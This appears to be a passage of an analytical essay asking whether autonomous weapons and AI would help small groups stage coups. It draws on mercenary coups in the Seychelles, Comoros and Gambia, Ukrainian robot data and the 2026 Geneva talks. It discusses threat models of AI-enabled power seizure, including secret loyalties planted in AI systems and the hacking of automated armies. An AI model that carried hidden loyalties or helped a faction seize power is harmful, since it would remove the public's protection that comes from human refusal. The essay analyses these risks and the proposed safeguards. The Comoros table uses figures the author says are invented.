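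Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Bidochko reports that in one of the brigades that uses the robots most, only 2 per cent of their tasks are combat, and nearly all the rest are carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. If that share held across the army, about 500 of the August missions were combat.

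### The argument that plotters will need fewer people

The best-known case for worrying about automation is *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or keep a state alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the government, and each of them can refuse. Their ability to refuse protects the public even when the law does not. If AI systems could do the soldiers' and officials' work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

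The history of mercenary coups supports the first part of this argument. Lamin Sanneh's attack in The Gambia failed partly because he needed about 160 soldiers to join him and none did. Autonomous weapons would avoid this problem because they don't have to be convinced that a coup will succeed before they take part.

Replacing hired fighters with autonomous weapons could also make a plot easier to keep secret, because fewer people would need to know about it. Mann's plan leaked through his recruits and associates. If each person who knew of a plot had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, cutting their number from 100 to 15 would raise the chance of keeping the secret from about 37 to about 86 per cent.

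Finally, machines do not refuse orders the way soldiers sometimes do, as when The Gambia's army would not fight to keep Yahya Jammeh in office in 2017. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI systems could allow the same kind of disobedience.

Automation may also make experienced fighters less important. Training soldiers to use autonomous systems takes between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS research summarised by The Decoder. Plotters would then depend less on small circles of veterans like the one Mann recruited from.

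However, a system's obedience depends on its design. A simple armed robot cannot refuse an order, but developers can train more advanced AI systems to refuse some requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make rules against helping with coups and check their systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Armies may resist some of this, because a weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one.

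### Insiders and outsiders

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025), a summary of an interview with Davidson, distinguishes three routes to power. In a military coup, plotters take over the automated forces a country already has. In what Davidson calls "self-built hard power", a private group makes its own. In the third, an elected leader uses AI to remove the checks on his power.

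Two of the three routes mainly concern people who are already inside the state or can get control of its forces. A president with an automated guard would not need to smuggle anything across a border. He would also have most of what outsiders lack, including officials who are used to obeying his office and recognition from foreign governments. If he wanted to stay after losing an election, the soldiers' refusal to support him might be the only obstacle, and automation would remove it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator building a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and put down uprisings.

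*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a non-state group might even build an automated military from scratch. Mercenaries could be one such group. In a large country this would take enormous industrial resources, as well as much more capable AI and robots than exist today. A micro-state could be taken with a smaller force. A few dozen men took the Seychelles in 1977, and matching them would not require a huge number of machines. Outsiders could conceivably use machines to seize a micro-state, at least briefly.

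Machines might have replaced the gunmen who took the Seychelles, but not France-Albert René, the prime minister whom the police obeyed. Without such a figure, a band with only armed robots would control a few buildings but not the government. It would have to threaten officials to make them work, which means watching thousands of people and understanding their jobs well enough to notice when they stall. A band with AI that could run a government by itself would not need those officials.

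*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the further possibility that attackers could take over an automated army by hacking it. A successful hack would have the same effect as a defection, without any soldier having to switch sides. This may be the most serious way automation could help outsiders, but a state weak enough to attract mercenaries is unlikely to have an automated army soon.

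Automation could also make mercenary coups harder. Several of the small bands counted on soldiers changing sides, and machines guarding a ruler cannot be persuaded to do so. If the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* is right, automation may mainly make rulers safer from both outsiders and their own people.

### Why machines would not free plotters from other people

A plot that depends on machines has more equipment to buy, move and hide. A single rifle was enough to expose Hoare's men. Equipment sometimes gets through, as the Gambian plotters' guns did, but sellers, shippers and customs officers might notice it, and any of them might talk. In the earlier example, if the 15 plotters had to involve 40 others to obtain and look after their machines, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 86 to about 58 per cent. Many of the 40 might not know what the machines were for, which would improve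 the odds, but they would also have less reason to keep quiet.

The machines also need a lot of human work. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that most ground robots are still remotely operated, so they mainly keep people out of danger and do not greatly reduce the number an army needs. Ukrainian brigades have repair workshops of 10 to 12 people for their uncrewed systems, according to Rivero. The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that people generally still had to identify targets for AI-assisted drones and adapt the software to new surroundings. Software trained on a battlefield in Ukraine would not necessarily be able to distinguish guards from civilian staff at a palace.

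Ground robots are often slow and often lose contact with their operators. In March 2026, one took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, averaging roughly two kilometres an hour over the round trip. It was crossing mined ground under drone attack, so it could presumably have gone faster in a quiet capital. Rivero also recalls spending nearly 40 minutes edging a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013 because its cameras gave such a poor view. Such delays matter because the successful coups depended on reaching several places before anyone understood what was happening.

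Radio jamming can cut the link between a machine and its operator, and it apparently saved Nicolás Maduro from the drones in Caracas. Jamming will be less of an obstacle as machines need less contact with people, and automated guidance has spread in Ukraine largely because it works without that link.

Suppliers may be harder to do without. Russia lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, earlier in 2026, according to The Strategist. Its forces turned to networks in which drones pass signals to one another. Russia could adapt because it has an arms industry and thousands of engineers. A small band would probably have no replacement if a company cut it off in the middle of a coup. But a company has to know who is using its product before it can act, and it might not find out within a few hours.

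Defenders can use machines too. Russia stopped the 28 robots with its own drones. Drone defence has spread so widely in Ukraine that the country's largest private delivery company now shoots down Russian attack drones, Kryzhanivska reported in October 2026. Few weak states could afford anything similar, and the poorest are likely to fall behind. But their foreign protectors would have the equipment. France sent nearly 1,400 troops to remove Denard in 1989, and a modern French force would bring drones and jammers that no group of exiles could match.

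### A machine guard for the Comoros

The presidential guard in the Comoros is a useful test because it was the most successful mercenary force of the period and did nearly every task on the list. By 1989 it had about 700 men, including some 30 European officers. No surviving record shows how many men were at each kind of post, so the figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Work | Men in 1989 | Men needed with machines |
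|---|---|---|
| Watching beaches, airports and the coast road | 200 | 50 |
| Guarding government buildings | 150 | 75 |
| Patrols, arrests and prison camps | 250 | 200 |
| Supplies, repairs and operating machines | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 700 | 455 |

On these assumptions, machines would reduce the number of men needed by about a third. Newswav reports a similar aim at a Ukrainian brigade, which wants ground robots to replace around 30 per cent of its infantry. The reduction comes mostly from watching and guarding, which are repetitive and happen in fixed places. Even if machines did all the work in the first two rows, the guard would still need 330 men. To go much lower, it would need machines that could arrest people and run a prison.

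Having fewer men would have affected the guard's internal balance of power more than its cost. If machines had filled many of the Comorians' posts, a mutiny like the one some of them planned in 1985 would have had less chance of success. The officers would have had less need to keep their men content, and Comorians would have lost one of their few ways to resist the officers.

President Abdallah's position would have depended on who controlled the machines. If the officers did, he would have depended on them even more than he did. If he had controlled the machines himself, he could have dismissed the officers in 1989 without asking France and South Africa for help. This assumes that he could have run the system without the officers, which seems unlikely because his country had few engineers.

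South Africa might have gained the most. If it had supplied autonomous weapons as well as money, and kept a way to switch them off, it could have disarmed much of the guard in a day. Denard would have known this and might have refused the weapons and kept human soldiers for that reason.

Autonomous weapons would probably not have saved Denard from the French. They can keep fighting when a battle is hopeless, but Denard gave up because he did not want to fight France, and he could just as easily have ordered them to stop.

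### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states had backed binding rules by the middle of the week.

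The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened their proposals during the last night. They first proposed a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and at about 2 a.m. an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, both had been dropped. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

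Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a failure. But a group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should bind states, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported. Russia and the United States can each veto a binding protocol. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They would get a stronger text, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

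A treaty would do little to restrain plotters directly, since people prepared to overthrow a government will not be deterred by a rule about weapons, but it could limit what manufacturers sell and to whom. It would not cover many of the machines in Ukraine, because an operator controls them. The convention also applies only to armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a ruler who used autonomous weapons to police his own capital might not violate it.
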